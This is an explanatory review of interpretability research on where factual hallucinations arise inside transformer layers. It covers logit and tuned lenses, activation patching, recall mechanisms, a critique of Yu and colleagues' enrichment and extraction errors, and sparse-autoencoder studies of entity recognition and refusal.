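# Where hallucinations arise in the layers of transformer language models, and how researchers try to locate them

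## What it means for a layer to cause a hallucination

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that the model presents as fact, or a statement that a supplied text does not support. Nearly all large language models today are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar steps called layers. The text enters at the bottom, and a prediction for the next token comes out at the top. Researchers trying to find the layer where a false prediction originates have variously identified early layers, middle layers, late layers, a handful of neurons, and no single place. They disagree partly because they studied different models and different errors, and partly because asking which layer is responsible can mean several things.

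### Kinds of hallucination

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines hallucination broadly, as content that is incorrect, self-contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. This definition suits a survey of remedies, but work on layers needs a finer one, because similar-looking errors can arise in quite different ways inside the model. Examples from another survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), show three kinds worth distinguishing.

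One kind of hallucination is a wrong fact about a well-known subject, such as when a model outputs that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah. Riyadh surely appeared as the capital many times in the training text, so the model's weights probably encode the right answer, but it did not reach the output.

Another kind of hallucination is an invented answer about a subject on which the model has stored little or nothing. For example, a model asked who first travelled to Mars answers that Sarah Collins did in 2022, though there is no right name to retrieve. A milder case is a question about a real person whom the training text hardly mentions.

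The last is a claim that a supplied text does not support. For example, a passage states that plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems, but when asked about the harms, the model answers that plastic disrupts recycling efforts in cities. Such a claim may be true. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text does not mention. Whether that counts as an error depends on the task. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) call errors "unfaithful" when judged against a source text and "non-factual" when judged against the world, and they study only non-factual errors.

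A model may fail to retrieve a fact it has learned, lack the fact altogether, or misread a passage in its prompt, and these failures need not involve the same layers. The recall experiments described below use short factual prompts with no passage attached, so they address factual errors but not unfaithful summaries.

### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which much of this research began, the vector has 1,600 entries, and 48 layers modify it in turn. Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. Its several attention heads each compute how much weight to give the current token and every earlier one, and copy information accordingly. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately, with a matrix multiplication,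 a nonlinear function and a second matrix multiplication. Many researchers treat the MLP as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the incoming vector retrieves stored content, and much factual knowledge seems to be retrieved there.

Both sublayers add their output to what is already present. For a given token, if h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) the attention output and m(ℓ) the feed-forward output, then

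h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

The vector h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state at that layer, and the running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the final token's vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Because of this additive structure, a wrong answer's final lead over a right one is, apart from the normalisation, a sum of contributions from the starting vector and all the layers. One might therefore try to trace the error to a single term in the sum.

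Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers often give a layer's relative depth, which is its number divided by the total. Layer 20 has a relative depth of 0.63 in a 32-layer model and 0.42 in the 48-layer version of GPT-2. Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, so a difference of one layer between two papers may only reflect how they number layers.

### Reading a hidden state

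The simplest way to look at an intermediate layer is to pretend that it is the last one. In 2020 nostalgebraist, in the blog post *interpreting GPT*, took GPT-2's hidden states from the middle of the stack, applied the model's own output step to them, and found that the resulting words mostly made sense. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", intermediate layers favoured the continuation "oreceptor", and later layers moved to the correct "oregressive". The post named the method the logit lens. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, with U for the unembedding matrix, it is

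LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · U

The model's real output has the same form, except that the bracket also includes everything the later layers add to h. The lens sets those additions to zero. This works as well as it does because layers add small changes to a common stream and so tend to keep using the same coordinates. But a network could instead rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, in which case the lens would produce gibberish.

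The logit lens often produces gibberish in early layers. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often just the input token. They also measured a bias in the lens. Averaged over many texts, it gives some words more or less probability than the model's final output does. This bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a matrix A and an offset b for each layer to adjust its hidden state h, so that LogitLens(A·h + b) comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

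Even with a better lens, the top-ranked tokens in early layers are mostly common words rather than drafts of the answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) ran the tuned lens on four open models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens came from the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, such as determiners and prepositions, compared with about a third at the output. The top token at the final layer differed from roughly 80% of those early guesses. To test whether the lens had just learned to favour common words, the team retrained it with a thousandfold reduction in how often the most frequent token could update it, and that token still dominated the early layers. A wrong top-ranked word in an early layer is therefore normal, in correct answers as much as in hallucinations.

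The lens can also miss information that is present in the network. The 2020 post runs GPT-2 on a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" is about to occur for the second time. The model completes it correctly, but "plasma" becomes the top prediction only in the very last layers. The information needed to copy the word must have been somewhere in the network all along, in a form that the output step does not turn into that word.

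Other methods train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts a label such as correct or hallucinated. Researchers usually score probes and other detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one, the hallucinated answer scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC measures how well a signal sorts the examples, but not whether the signal had any part in producing them.

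### Removing and replacing

Researchers intervene on a component to find out what it does, rather than what information can be read from it. In ablation, a crude form of intervention, they set the component's output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and see how the model's answer changes.

Ablation is hard to interpret because a hidden state contains many kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's internal vectors reflect that the text is in English, concerns the Colosseum and states a location, and an ablation that disturbs any of these will spoil the answer "Rome". Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the vector at one chosen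 place with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place carries information about which landmark is meant. Everything the two prompts share, including the language and the request for a location, stays the same. Repeating the swap at every layer maps where the model carries the landmark information. Using saved vectors from an Italian prompt about the Colosseum would instead map where the model represents the language.

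Patching can be done in two directions, which test different claims. Copying a vector from a run that works into one that fails shows whether the vector is sufficient to restore the right behaviour. Copying from the failing run into the working one shows whether the original vector was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an answer needs two components together, corrupting either one breaks it, but repairing only one in a run where both have failed doesn't restore it. If either component alone is enough, repairing one restores the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't break it.

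### How a model recalls a correct fact

Explaining hallucinations requires an account of correct recall to compare them with. The standard one comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and for GPT-J, a 28-layer open model, and kept only those that the model completed correctly. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", for example, they call "Beats Music" the subject and "Apple" the attribute to recall, while the rest of the prompt expresses the relation.

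The process starts at the last token of the subject, whose vector gains information related to the subject in the early layers. To measure this, the team projected the vector onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and calculated what share of the top 50 words also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. That share rises through the layers to nearly 50%. When they switched off the feed-forward sublayers at that token for ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2, the share fell by about 88% on average, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. So the early feed-forward sublayers add most of this information.

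Meanwhile the relation has to reach the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Geva and colleagues traced this by blocking attention from the last token to other tokens, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the relation words cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject had its effect later, in the middle and upper layers, where it cut the probability by up to 60%. The last token therefore receives the relation before the subject.

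In the last step, upper attention layers usually pick "Apple" out of everything the subject vector holds. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was the top word in at least one layer's attention output when that output was projected onto the vocabulary, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward sublayers. The attention layers do select the answer, because it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject vector itself. Research on factual hallucination now usually starts from this sequence of enrichment, relation and extraction.

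This route is typical but not universal. Nearly a third of the correct GPT-2 answers showed no extraction by attention. The measurements also depend on vocabulary projection, which Geva and colleagues call only approximate in early layers, and both of their models are of the GPT type. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated this kind of analysis on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models followed the pattern, and early feed-forward sublayers mattered most. In Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, early attention sublayers mattered more. A DeepSeek model behaved like Qwen, but it is a Qwen network that DeepSeek trained further, so it is hardly independent evidence. The methods also disagreed at first on the Qwen models. Restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, but replacing them with corrupted versions had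 almost none. The two findings agreed only when the researchers used a harsher intervention and set the outputs to zero.

The order in which the relation and the subject begin to control the answer carries over between models more safely than any layer number. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used patching at the last token of fill-in-the-blank prompts to find the layer from which each takes control. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the relation took control at layer 10 and the subject at layer 20. Across four models from three families (two Llama models, a Qwen model and Phi-2), the relation took control 10 to 16 layers before the subject, a gap of 31 to 44% of the depth. The subject took control at relative depths ranging from 0.63 in Llama-3-8B to 0.89 in Qwen2.5-3B.

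### Three questions in one

The question of which layer causes a hallucination combines three separate questions: where an observer can detect that an error is coming, where the model produces the error, and where an intervention can correct it.

Agarwal's experiments show that, even for correct answers, the layer where a probe can read a fact may differ from the layer where that fact determines the prediction. Agarwal gave the model the prompt "The capital of France is" and replaced the vector at the token "France" with the one for "Japan". In early and middle layers, this switched the answer to "Tokyo" 90 to 100% of the time, while the same swap at the last token of the prompt worked about 2.4% of the time. In late layers, the swap worked 88 to 97% of the time at the last token and 2 to 4% at the country. The country's identity is therefore available from the earliest layers, but it governs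 the prediction only after attention has carried it to the end of the prompt. A probe at the country's token could identify the country at a layer where the last token, which makes the prediction, does not yet depend on it.

An invented model with four layers is enough to show the difference between producing an error and correcting one. Suppose a question about a little-known subject has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and each layer adds a fixed amount to the wrong answer's lead over the right one. The lead starts at zero, the layers do not influence each other, and the model hallucinates if the final lead is positive.

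| Layer | Adds to the wrong answer's lead | Lead after this layer | Final lead with this layer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.8 |
| 3 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 4 | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 |

The wrong answer's final score is 0.3 higher than the right answer's. A researcher who reads the residual stream with a logit lens finds the right answer ahead after layers 1, 2 and 3 and behind only after layer 4, and concludes that the last layer replaced a correct answer with a false one. Another researcher, who removes one layer at a time, finds that the answer is corrected without either layer 3 or layer 4, and concludes that the upper half of the model caused the error.

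Now suppose that for a well-known subject, layer 2 contributes −2.0 and the other layers contribute the same amounts as here. The total is then −1.2, so the model answers correctly by a comfortable margin. Patching that −2.0 into the failing run also corrects it, so by this test the fault lies in layer 2, which gave the right answer too little support. Yet layer 2 looks normal in the failing run. Its contribution favours the right answer, the right answer's lead is largest just after it, and removing the layer makes the hallucination worse. Layers 3 and 4 push towards the wrong answer in both runs, but the model still answers correctly for the well-known subject.

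All of these measurements are correct. The wrong answer takes the lead at layer 4, it wins only if layers 3 and 4 are present, and the failing run diverges from a successful one at layer 2. Which of these layers counts as the cause depends on whether the failing run is compared with the same model minus a layer, or with the same model answering about a subject on which it has stored more information.

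Reading gives a different result again when there are successful runs for comparison. After layer 2, the lead is −1.5 for the obscure subject and −3.0 for the famous one. A probe trained on many cases of both kinds could detect that difference and flag the hallucination two layers before the wrong answer moves ahead. Correction is the least informative method for finding where a hallucination originates, because any push of more than 0.3 towards the right answer, after any layer, repairs the output. That includes a push after layer 1, which showed no fault in any of the tests.

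In a real model, layers influence each other. The contributions of layers 3 and 4 would depend on layer 2's output, and the final normalisation rescales the whole sum. Other components sometimes compensate for a missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components replaced about 70% of what an ablated component had supplied. Filling in the last column of the table for a real model therefore requires a separate run of the altered model for each entry, rather than subtraction.

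## The view that errors arise where facts are retrieved and selected

In Geva and colleagues' account of correct recall, early feed-forward sublayers gather information about the subject, and later attention sublayers pick the answer out of it. Recall could fail because the early layers add too little information to the subject's vector, or because attention copies the wrong item from a vector that also holds the right one. If hallucinations are failures of this kind, they typically arise at one of two depths rather than in a single layer.

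In 2024, Yu and colleagues made an early and detailed case that errors arise where facts are retrieved and selected, using three open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters: the chat version of Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J. Their evidence that the errors fall into two groups is stronger than their evidence for what causes each group. Later work also describes an internal signal for whether the subject is familiar, which seems to influence both later recall and whether the model answers at all.

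### Two ways for recall to fail

The test prompts come from ParaRel, a dataset of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object. Hand-written templates turn each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is", which should continue with "Dutch". Yu and colleagues kept only relations that allow one right object per subject, such as native language, record label and location of headquarters, which left about 80,000 prompts. They treated the most probable next token that starts with a capital letter as the model's answer. If that token did not begin the right object, they counted the answer as a hallucination.

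They then used the logit lens to sort the hallucinations into two types. At the last token of the subject, they projected each feed-forward sublayer's addition to the residual stream onto the vocabulary and looked up the rank of the right answer. They counted the answer as retrieved if it reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, which means rank 320 for Llama-2 and rank 502 for Pythia and GPT-J, which have larger vocabularies. They called an error an answer extraction error if the model had retrieved the right answer but gave another, and a knowledge enrichment error if it had never retrieved the right answer. In the vast majority of prompts that the models complete correctly, the right answer passes the cut-off.

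| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered correctly | 25,204 | 10,277 | 8,646 |
| Prompts answered wrongly | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment errors, share of wrong answers | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors, share of wrong answers | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

By this count, Llama-2 usually has the fact and fails to use it, while GPT-J usually lacks it.

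The team next measured how strongly the attention output at the last token of the prompt favours the right answer over the 100 tokens that the feed-forward sublayers had promoted most at the subject. Attention separates the right answer from these tokens much better in correct completions than in either kind of error. The early and middle feed-forward sublayers supply little information about the right answer in an enrichment error, whereas in an extraction error they supply a good deal and attention still fails to single out the answer.

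The two groups also differ on measures that do not involve the logit lens. Averaged over the three models, the inner product between the input vectors of the subject and the right answer is 1.17 in extraction errors and 0.47 in enrichment errors. For the subject and the wrong answer, the figures are 1.69 and 0.81. Extraction errors therefore tend to involve subjects with strong associations, including with the wrong answer. Extraction errors are also easier to disturb. When Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's input vectors, the model still preferred the wrong answer in 45% of noise samples for extraction errors, compared with 86% for enrichment errors. They suggest that the model in an extraction error is close to giving the right answer.

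Training history offers some further support. In the first version of the paper, titled *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (2024), Yu, Cao and colleagues followed a smaller Pythia model through 32 saved stages of training. Over roughly the first half of training, the lower feed-forward sublayers learned to promote the right answer, both for facts that the finished model gets right and for those where its error lies in the upper layers. For facts where the error lies in the lower layers, they learned to push against the right answer. The upper attention sublayers began to pick out right answers only after the feed-forward sublayers had matured, and only for facts that the finished model gets right. One would expect this order if recall has two stages and the later stage depends on the earlier one.

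### Problems with the sorting

Yu and colleagues posted that first version in March 2024 and revised it in June under the title *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. The November conference version agrees with the June revision on all the points below. Several of these points look like leftovers from the first version, which used a different sorting rule and a different selection of prompts.

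Yu and colleagues write that the models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, which would fit the idea that the models are guessing. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Their published data do not support the claim. The entropy in their table is 4.54 for enrichment errors and 4.76 for extraction errors, so the models were slightly less certain when they made extraction errors. In the first version of the paper, the figures for Llama-2 were 4.39 for errors from the lower layers and 4.17 for errors from the upper layers, which does match the claim. Yu and colleagues apparently kept the claim after the numbers changed.

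A larger problem is that some of these errors may be statements the model would never have made. Suppose a model would continue "Asprey's headquarters are in" with "the heart of London". The team considered only capitalised tokens, so they would score the model's best capitalised guess instead, and the guess they list for this prompt is "New". They dropped prompts for which no capitalised token was among the 50 most probable. Judging by the counts in the table, this removed well over a third of the prompts for Llama-2 and about 60% for GPT-J. The prompts therefore often fail to elicit a name, and among those that remain, a "hallucination" may be a token that the model ranked 30th.

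Some templates are also ambiguous about the kind of answer they need. One of the paper's examples is "Korrespodent is formed in", which a model completes with "April". The right answer is Ukraine, so Yu and colleagues class this as an enrichment error. But a month can also follow "formed in", so the model may have taken the sentence to be about a date. That would be a failure to identify the relation, which neither of the two categories covers.

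The paper's main example of an extraction error is mislabelled. The model completes "Vladmir Nabokov was born in" with "Russia", and Yu and colleagues count this as a hallucination because their data list Germany as the answer. Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, Russia, so the model was right. One bad label among tens of thousands of prompts is weak evidence that the overall shares are wrong, but the team chose this example to explain the category.

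The top-1% rule is also more lenient than it sounds, because the right answer can pass at any layer. If its rank were random and independent at each of 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. For GPT-J's 28 layers, the probability is about 25%, not far below the 32.7% of its errors that count as extraction errors under the rule. The true rate of accidental passes could be lower or higher, because a token's ranks at different layers are not independent, and the names of countries and languages probably rank higher than a random token for many subjects. Testing how often a randomly chosen wrong country passes would give an estimate, but the paper does not include this comparison.

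For Llama-2 and Pythia, the share of extraction errors is far above this chance level, so at least some of them are probably real. The comparison between models is harder to trust. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J makes so many enrichment errors because it lacks general world knowledge. Yet Pythia was slightly less accurate than GPT-J, on a somewhat different set of remaining prompts, and only 30.2% of Pythia's errors are classified as missing knowledge under the rule. Belrose and colleagues showed that the logit lens works better on some models than on others, so the difference between GPT-J and Pythia could come from the lens. Yu and colleagues list their reliance on the logit lens as a limitation and recommend the tuned lens for future work.

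### What the patching runs measured

The logit lens can show that information about the right answer is missing, but not that its absence produced the error. To test for causes, Yu and colleagues ran each failing prompt three times and tracked the quantity

y = log [ p(wrong answer) / p(right answer) ]

which is positive when the model prefers the wrong answer. The first run is the ordinary one. In the second run they add random noise to the subject's input vectors and keep the noise samples that make the model more truthful. In the third run they keep the noise, exchange the output of one sublayer for its output in another run, and see how y changes.

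Early feed-forward sublayers at the subject had the largest effects for enrichment errors, while upper attention sublayers at the last token of the prompt had the largest effects for extraction errors. This is the strongest result in the paper because the team had formed the two groups by reading vectors, and an intervention then separated them at roughly the depths the theory predicts.

The paper describes the vector replacement in two incompatible ways, and the meaning of the effect depends on which is correct. In the description of the third run, a vector from the hallucinating run replaces one in the noisy, more truthful run. A few lines later, a vector from the truthful run replaces one in the hallucinating run. Yu and colleagues define the effect as y in the third run minus y in the first, and call it a decrease in hallucination.

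The experimenters most likely put vectors from the hallucinating run into the noisy run. According to the appendix, the noise lowers y from 11.7 to 2.3 on average. Suppose that putting one vector from the hallucinating run into the noisy run raises y from 2.3 to 3.3. The published formula gives 3.3 − 11.7 = −8.4, which can hardly be the effect of one vector. If instead a vector from the noisy run lowers y in the hallucinating run from 11.7 to 10.7, the formula gives −1.0. A helpful replacement would then get a negative score, but the paper plots its effects on colour scales that start at zero. In the March version, Yu and colleagues subtracted the second run from the third instead, which gives 3.3 − 2.3 = +1.0 in the first case. That formula fits both the description of the third run and the plots.

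If so, the experiment shows which vectors can restore a wrong answer's lead, but not whether repairing them would remove a hallucination, which is what Yu and colleagues set out to test.

The rule for choosing the noise is also in doubt. The published paper says the team kept only noise that made the model prefer the right answer, and gives the condition as y < 1. But preferring the right answer requires y < 0. At y = 1 the wrong answer is still about 2.7 times as probable as the right one. Even y < 1 cannot have produced the appendix's average of 2.3, since numbers below 1 cannot average more than 1. In the first version, which reports the same 11.7 and 2.3, the team kept any noise that lowered y. Either the experiment still used the old rule, or the appendix reports an old experiment. The strength of the noise is unclear too. The main text sets it at three times the normal variation of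 the input vectors, a level the first version had rejected as often too weak to change the ratio much.

The averages suggest that the noisy run is a poor stand-in for successful recall. A value of 11.7 means that the wrong answer is about 120,000 times as probable as the right one, and at 2.3 it is still ten times as probable. 71.1% of random noise samples moved the model in the truthful direction. Random noise can't supply a missing fact, but it can obscure the subject so that the model no longer favours an answer it associates with that subject. The wrong answer's lead then shrinks without any recall of the truth. Restoring a vector from the original run would bring back some of the association. On this reading, the patching shows where the subject promotes the wrong answer, which is in the same sublayers that correct recall uses. It doesn't show that those sublayers malfunction.

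The published test also leaves out a possible source of hallucination, the upper feed-forward sublayers at the end of the prompt. It covers only feed-forward outputs at the last subject token and attention outputs at the last token of the prompt. In the first version, the team patched more widely, found large effects from these upper sublayers as well, and named them as an important source of hallucination. The team dropped them from the explanation in the later version without presenting evidence against them.

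### Training both stages

If the diagnosis is right, a treatment aimed at both stages should work better than ordinary training. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on questions they had answered wrongly, with an additional loss that they call Mechanistic Hallucination Mitigation. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the right answer at the model's output. The additional loss applies the logit lens to sublayers in the middle of the network and rewards two things there: a high probability of the right answer in the feed-forward outputs, and a high ratio of right to wrong answer in the attention outputs. With y for the right answer and y′ for the wrong one, it is

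L = −Σ log p_MLP(y) − Σ log [ p_attention(y) / p_attention(y′) ]

where each sum runs over a chosen range of layers. The team adds this to the ordinary loss.

They used Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In each cell of the next table, the first number is accuracy on reworded versions of the training questions, and the second is the percentage of previously correct answers that remain correct. The comparison methods are a prompt with five solved examples, ordinary fine-tuning, MEND (which learns to make targeted changes to weights) and DoLa (a decoding method that contrasts late layers with earlier ones).

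| Method | Llama-2, Natural Questions | Llama-2, TruthfulQA | Pythia, Natural Questions | Pythia, TruthfulQA | GPT-J, Natural Questions | GPT-J, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 27.5 / 91.7 | 36.8 / 97.9 | 22.6 / 98.5 | 28.3 / 92.0 | 13.8 / 74.9 | 30.6 / 96.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8 / 82.3 | 44.1 / 96.5 | 37.9 / 89.9 | 34.7 / 96.7 | 34.4 / 86.0 | 46.0 / 92.3 |
| MEND | 39.8 / 86.9 | 33.7 / 40.5 | 34.3 / 91.8 | 25.4 / 50.4 | 36.7 / 89.2 | 33.3 / 83.7 |
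| DoLa | 27.0 / 69.6 | 43.4 / 81.0 | 23.8 / 66.5 | 46.6 / 88.4 | 16.8 / 71.7 | 37.9 / 90.0 |
| Two-stage loss | 47.6 / 95.5 | 48.2 / 95.6 | 46.9 / 92.4 | 45.9 / 93.5 | 43.8 / 89.4 | 49.7 / 95.8 |

The two-stage loss has the highest accuracy in five of the six columns and is slightly behind DoLa in the other. It beats ordinary fine-tuning by 3.7 to 11.2 points, which is the more relevant comparison because DoLa and the five-example prompt had no access to the answers to the training questions. The test questions are rewordings of questions whose answers the model has just learned, so the experiment measures how well a method teaches particular facts. It can't show whether the two-stage loss makes the model hallucinate less in general, because it includes no new questions that the original model got wrong.

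The gain also doesn't confirm the diagnosis. Yu and colleagues locate enrichment errors in the early feed-forward sublayers, but they apply both parts of the additional loss to layers 20 to 25. Those layers lie at relative depths of 0.63 to 0.78 in Llama-2 and Pythia, and 0.71 to 0.89 in GPT-J. The team chose them because, in their measurements, the sublayers write most information about the right answer in what they call the middle layers. Training could still alter the early layers, since gradients from a loss at layer 20 reach every layer below it, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early enrichment.

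The paper reports no runs with the same loss applied at other layers, where a smaller gain would show that the location matters. In the appendix, the team varied only the weight of the additional loss and found that values from 0.1 to 1.0 generally work well. They also did not try the feed-forward and attention parts separately. Perhaps any extra reward for the right answer inside the network would have helped as much.

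In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested a much narrower intervention, on attention alone. They studied questions that assume something false, like the question about who first travelled to Mars. Constraining only about 1% of a model's attention heads improved its performance by nearly 20%, so a few heads evidently contribute a lot to this kind of error. But a question with a false premise has no right answer that attention could fail to extract, so the result doesn't show that these errors are extraction errors in Yu and colleagues' sense.

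### Recognising the subject

Enrichment errors don't explain why a model answers questions about a subject it has stored little about. It could decline, and chat models sometimes do. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a signal that separates familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into more interpretable parts. A single entry in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because models seem to represent concepts as directions that involve many entries at once. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of such directions and tries to rebuild each hidden state x from just a few of them:

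a(x) = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x ≈ a(x) · W_dec + b_dec

The first line computes a(x), which contains an activation for every direction in the dictionary. Researchers call each entry of a(x) a latent. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second line sums the directions, which are the rows of W_dec, weighted by their activations. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the number of nonzero activations. Without the second penalty, the network could spread every hidden state over thousands of directions, none of which would need to mean anything.

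Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They acknowledge that the labels are imperfect, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or fail on the particular attributes they chose. At the last token of each name, they recorded how often each latent was active for known and for unknown subjects. A latent's separation score is the difference between these two rates. A latent active for 90% of unknown subjects and 5% of known ones, for instance, would score 0.85 as a detector of unknown subjects.

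Some latents were active almost exclusively for one group, and the best of them worked across all four types of subject. The latent for known subjects responds to "Michael Jordan", while the one for unknown subjects responds to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men" (the real film is *12 Angry Men*). In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, separation scores rise until about layer 9 and then level off. Ferrando and colleagues call these the middle layers, although layer 9 is only about 35% of the way through the model. Latents in earlier layers tend to work for fewer types of subject.

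The team also tested the latents on 283 song titles from after the models' training data ended. The latents for unknown subjects were active more often on these titles and the latents for known subjects less often, as expected if the latents track what the model has learned.

To find out whether the model uses these signals, the team steered it. They added a multiple of a latent's direction d to the hidden state x,

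x_new = x + α · d

at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. In 100 questions about unknown subjects, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B normally refuses some of the time. With the direction for unknown subjects added, it refused almost always, and it also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. With the direction for known subjects, refusals fell slightly, and the model invented an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The team also altered the weights so that no component could write along the direction for unknown subjects. Refusals then fell sharply.

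The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, which had not yet learned to refuse questions as an assistant. Later training apparently connected a signal that already existed in the base model to refusing.

The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and a vector that long could disrupt a model whatever its direction. The team controlled for this by adding other randomly chosen latents at the same strength. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, so the near-total refusal may be limited to the smallest model.

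The steering also affects recall. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in layers 18 and 20 move attributes from the subject to the end of the prompt, much as in Geva and colleagues' extraction step. These heads attend more to known subjects than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the direction for unknown subjects, the heads attended less to the name, even when the subject was well known to the model. Adding the direction for known subjects had the opposite effect.

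This makes enrichment failures harder to distinguish from extraction failures. When a model has retrieved the right answer but attends to it weakly, Yu and colleagues treat the error as a failure of the upper layers. In the steering experiment, attention in layers 18 and 20 weakens because of a change about ten layers earlier, even though the model has learned plenty about the subject. A researcher who looked only at the upper heads would conclude that extraction had failed there. Some natural extraction errors could arise this way, such as when a model knows a person but does not recognise an unusual spelling of the name. Ferrando and colleagues did not test how often that happens.

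Their results also show that a recognition signal doesn't by itself prevent hallucination. The latent for unknown subjects is active for most of them, but the unmodified chat model still answers many questions about them. When asked whether it is sure it knows a subject, Gemma 2 2B leans towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifts this only a little. An observer could therefore often detect at around layer 9 that the subject is unfamiliar, but whether the model answers anyway depends on how strongly later layers respond.

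Recognizing a subject is also different from knowing a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched separately for latents that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, excluding questions the model refused to answer. The best one, in layer 13 of the 18-layer chat model Gemma 2B, separated them with an AUROC of 0.73, a much weaker result than the near-complete separation of known from unknown subjects. On ordinary text, this latent activates on passages about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as the unknown cause of a fire.

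### A default refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward sublayers with a more interpretable approximation and traced which of its features, the counterparts of latents, influence which others. They found a group of features that promote declining to answer and are active by default when the model responds to a user. Features for known entities suppress this group, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan. An invented name such as Michael Batkin doesn't activate the known-entity features, so the model declines to answer.

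On this account, a hallucination occurs when the known-entity features suppress the refusal although the model lacks the particular fact. In Anthropic's example, a model asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model could not recall a suitable paper and produced a plausible one. Yu and colleagues would presumably call this an enrichment error, but their framework covers only the missing fact, not the suppression of the refusal that would otherwise have kept the model from answering.

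Both recognition studies found that known-entity signals reduce refusals, although they used different models and methods. However, in Anthropic's circuit the model refuses unless something stops it, whereas in Gemma 2 2B the direction for unknown subjects had a much larger effect on refusals than the direction for known ones. Anthropic's evidence comes from detailed study of a few prompts, which can show that the mechanism exists but not what share of the model's hallucinations it explains.

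## The view that late layers replace a correct answer with a wrong one

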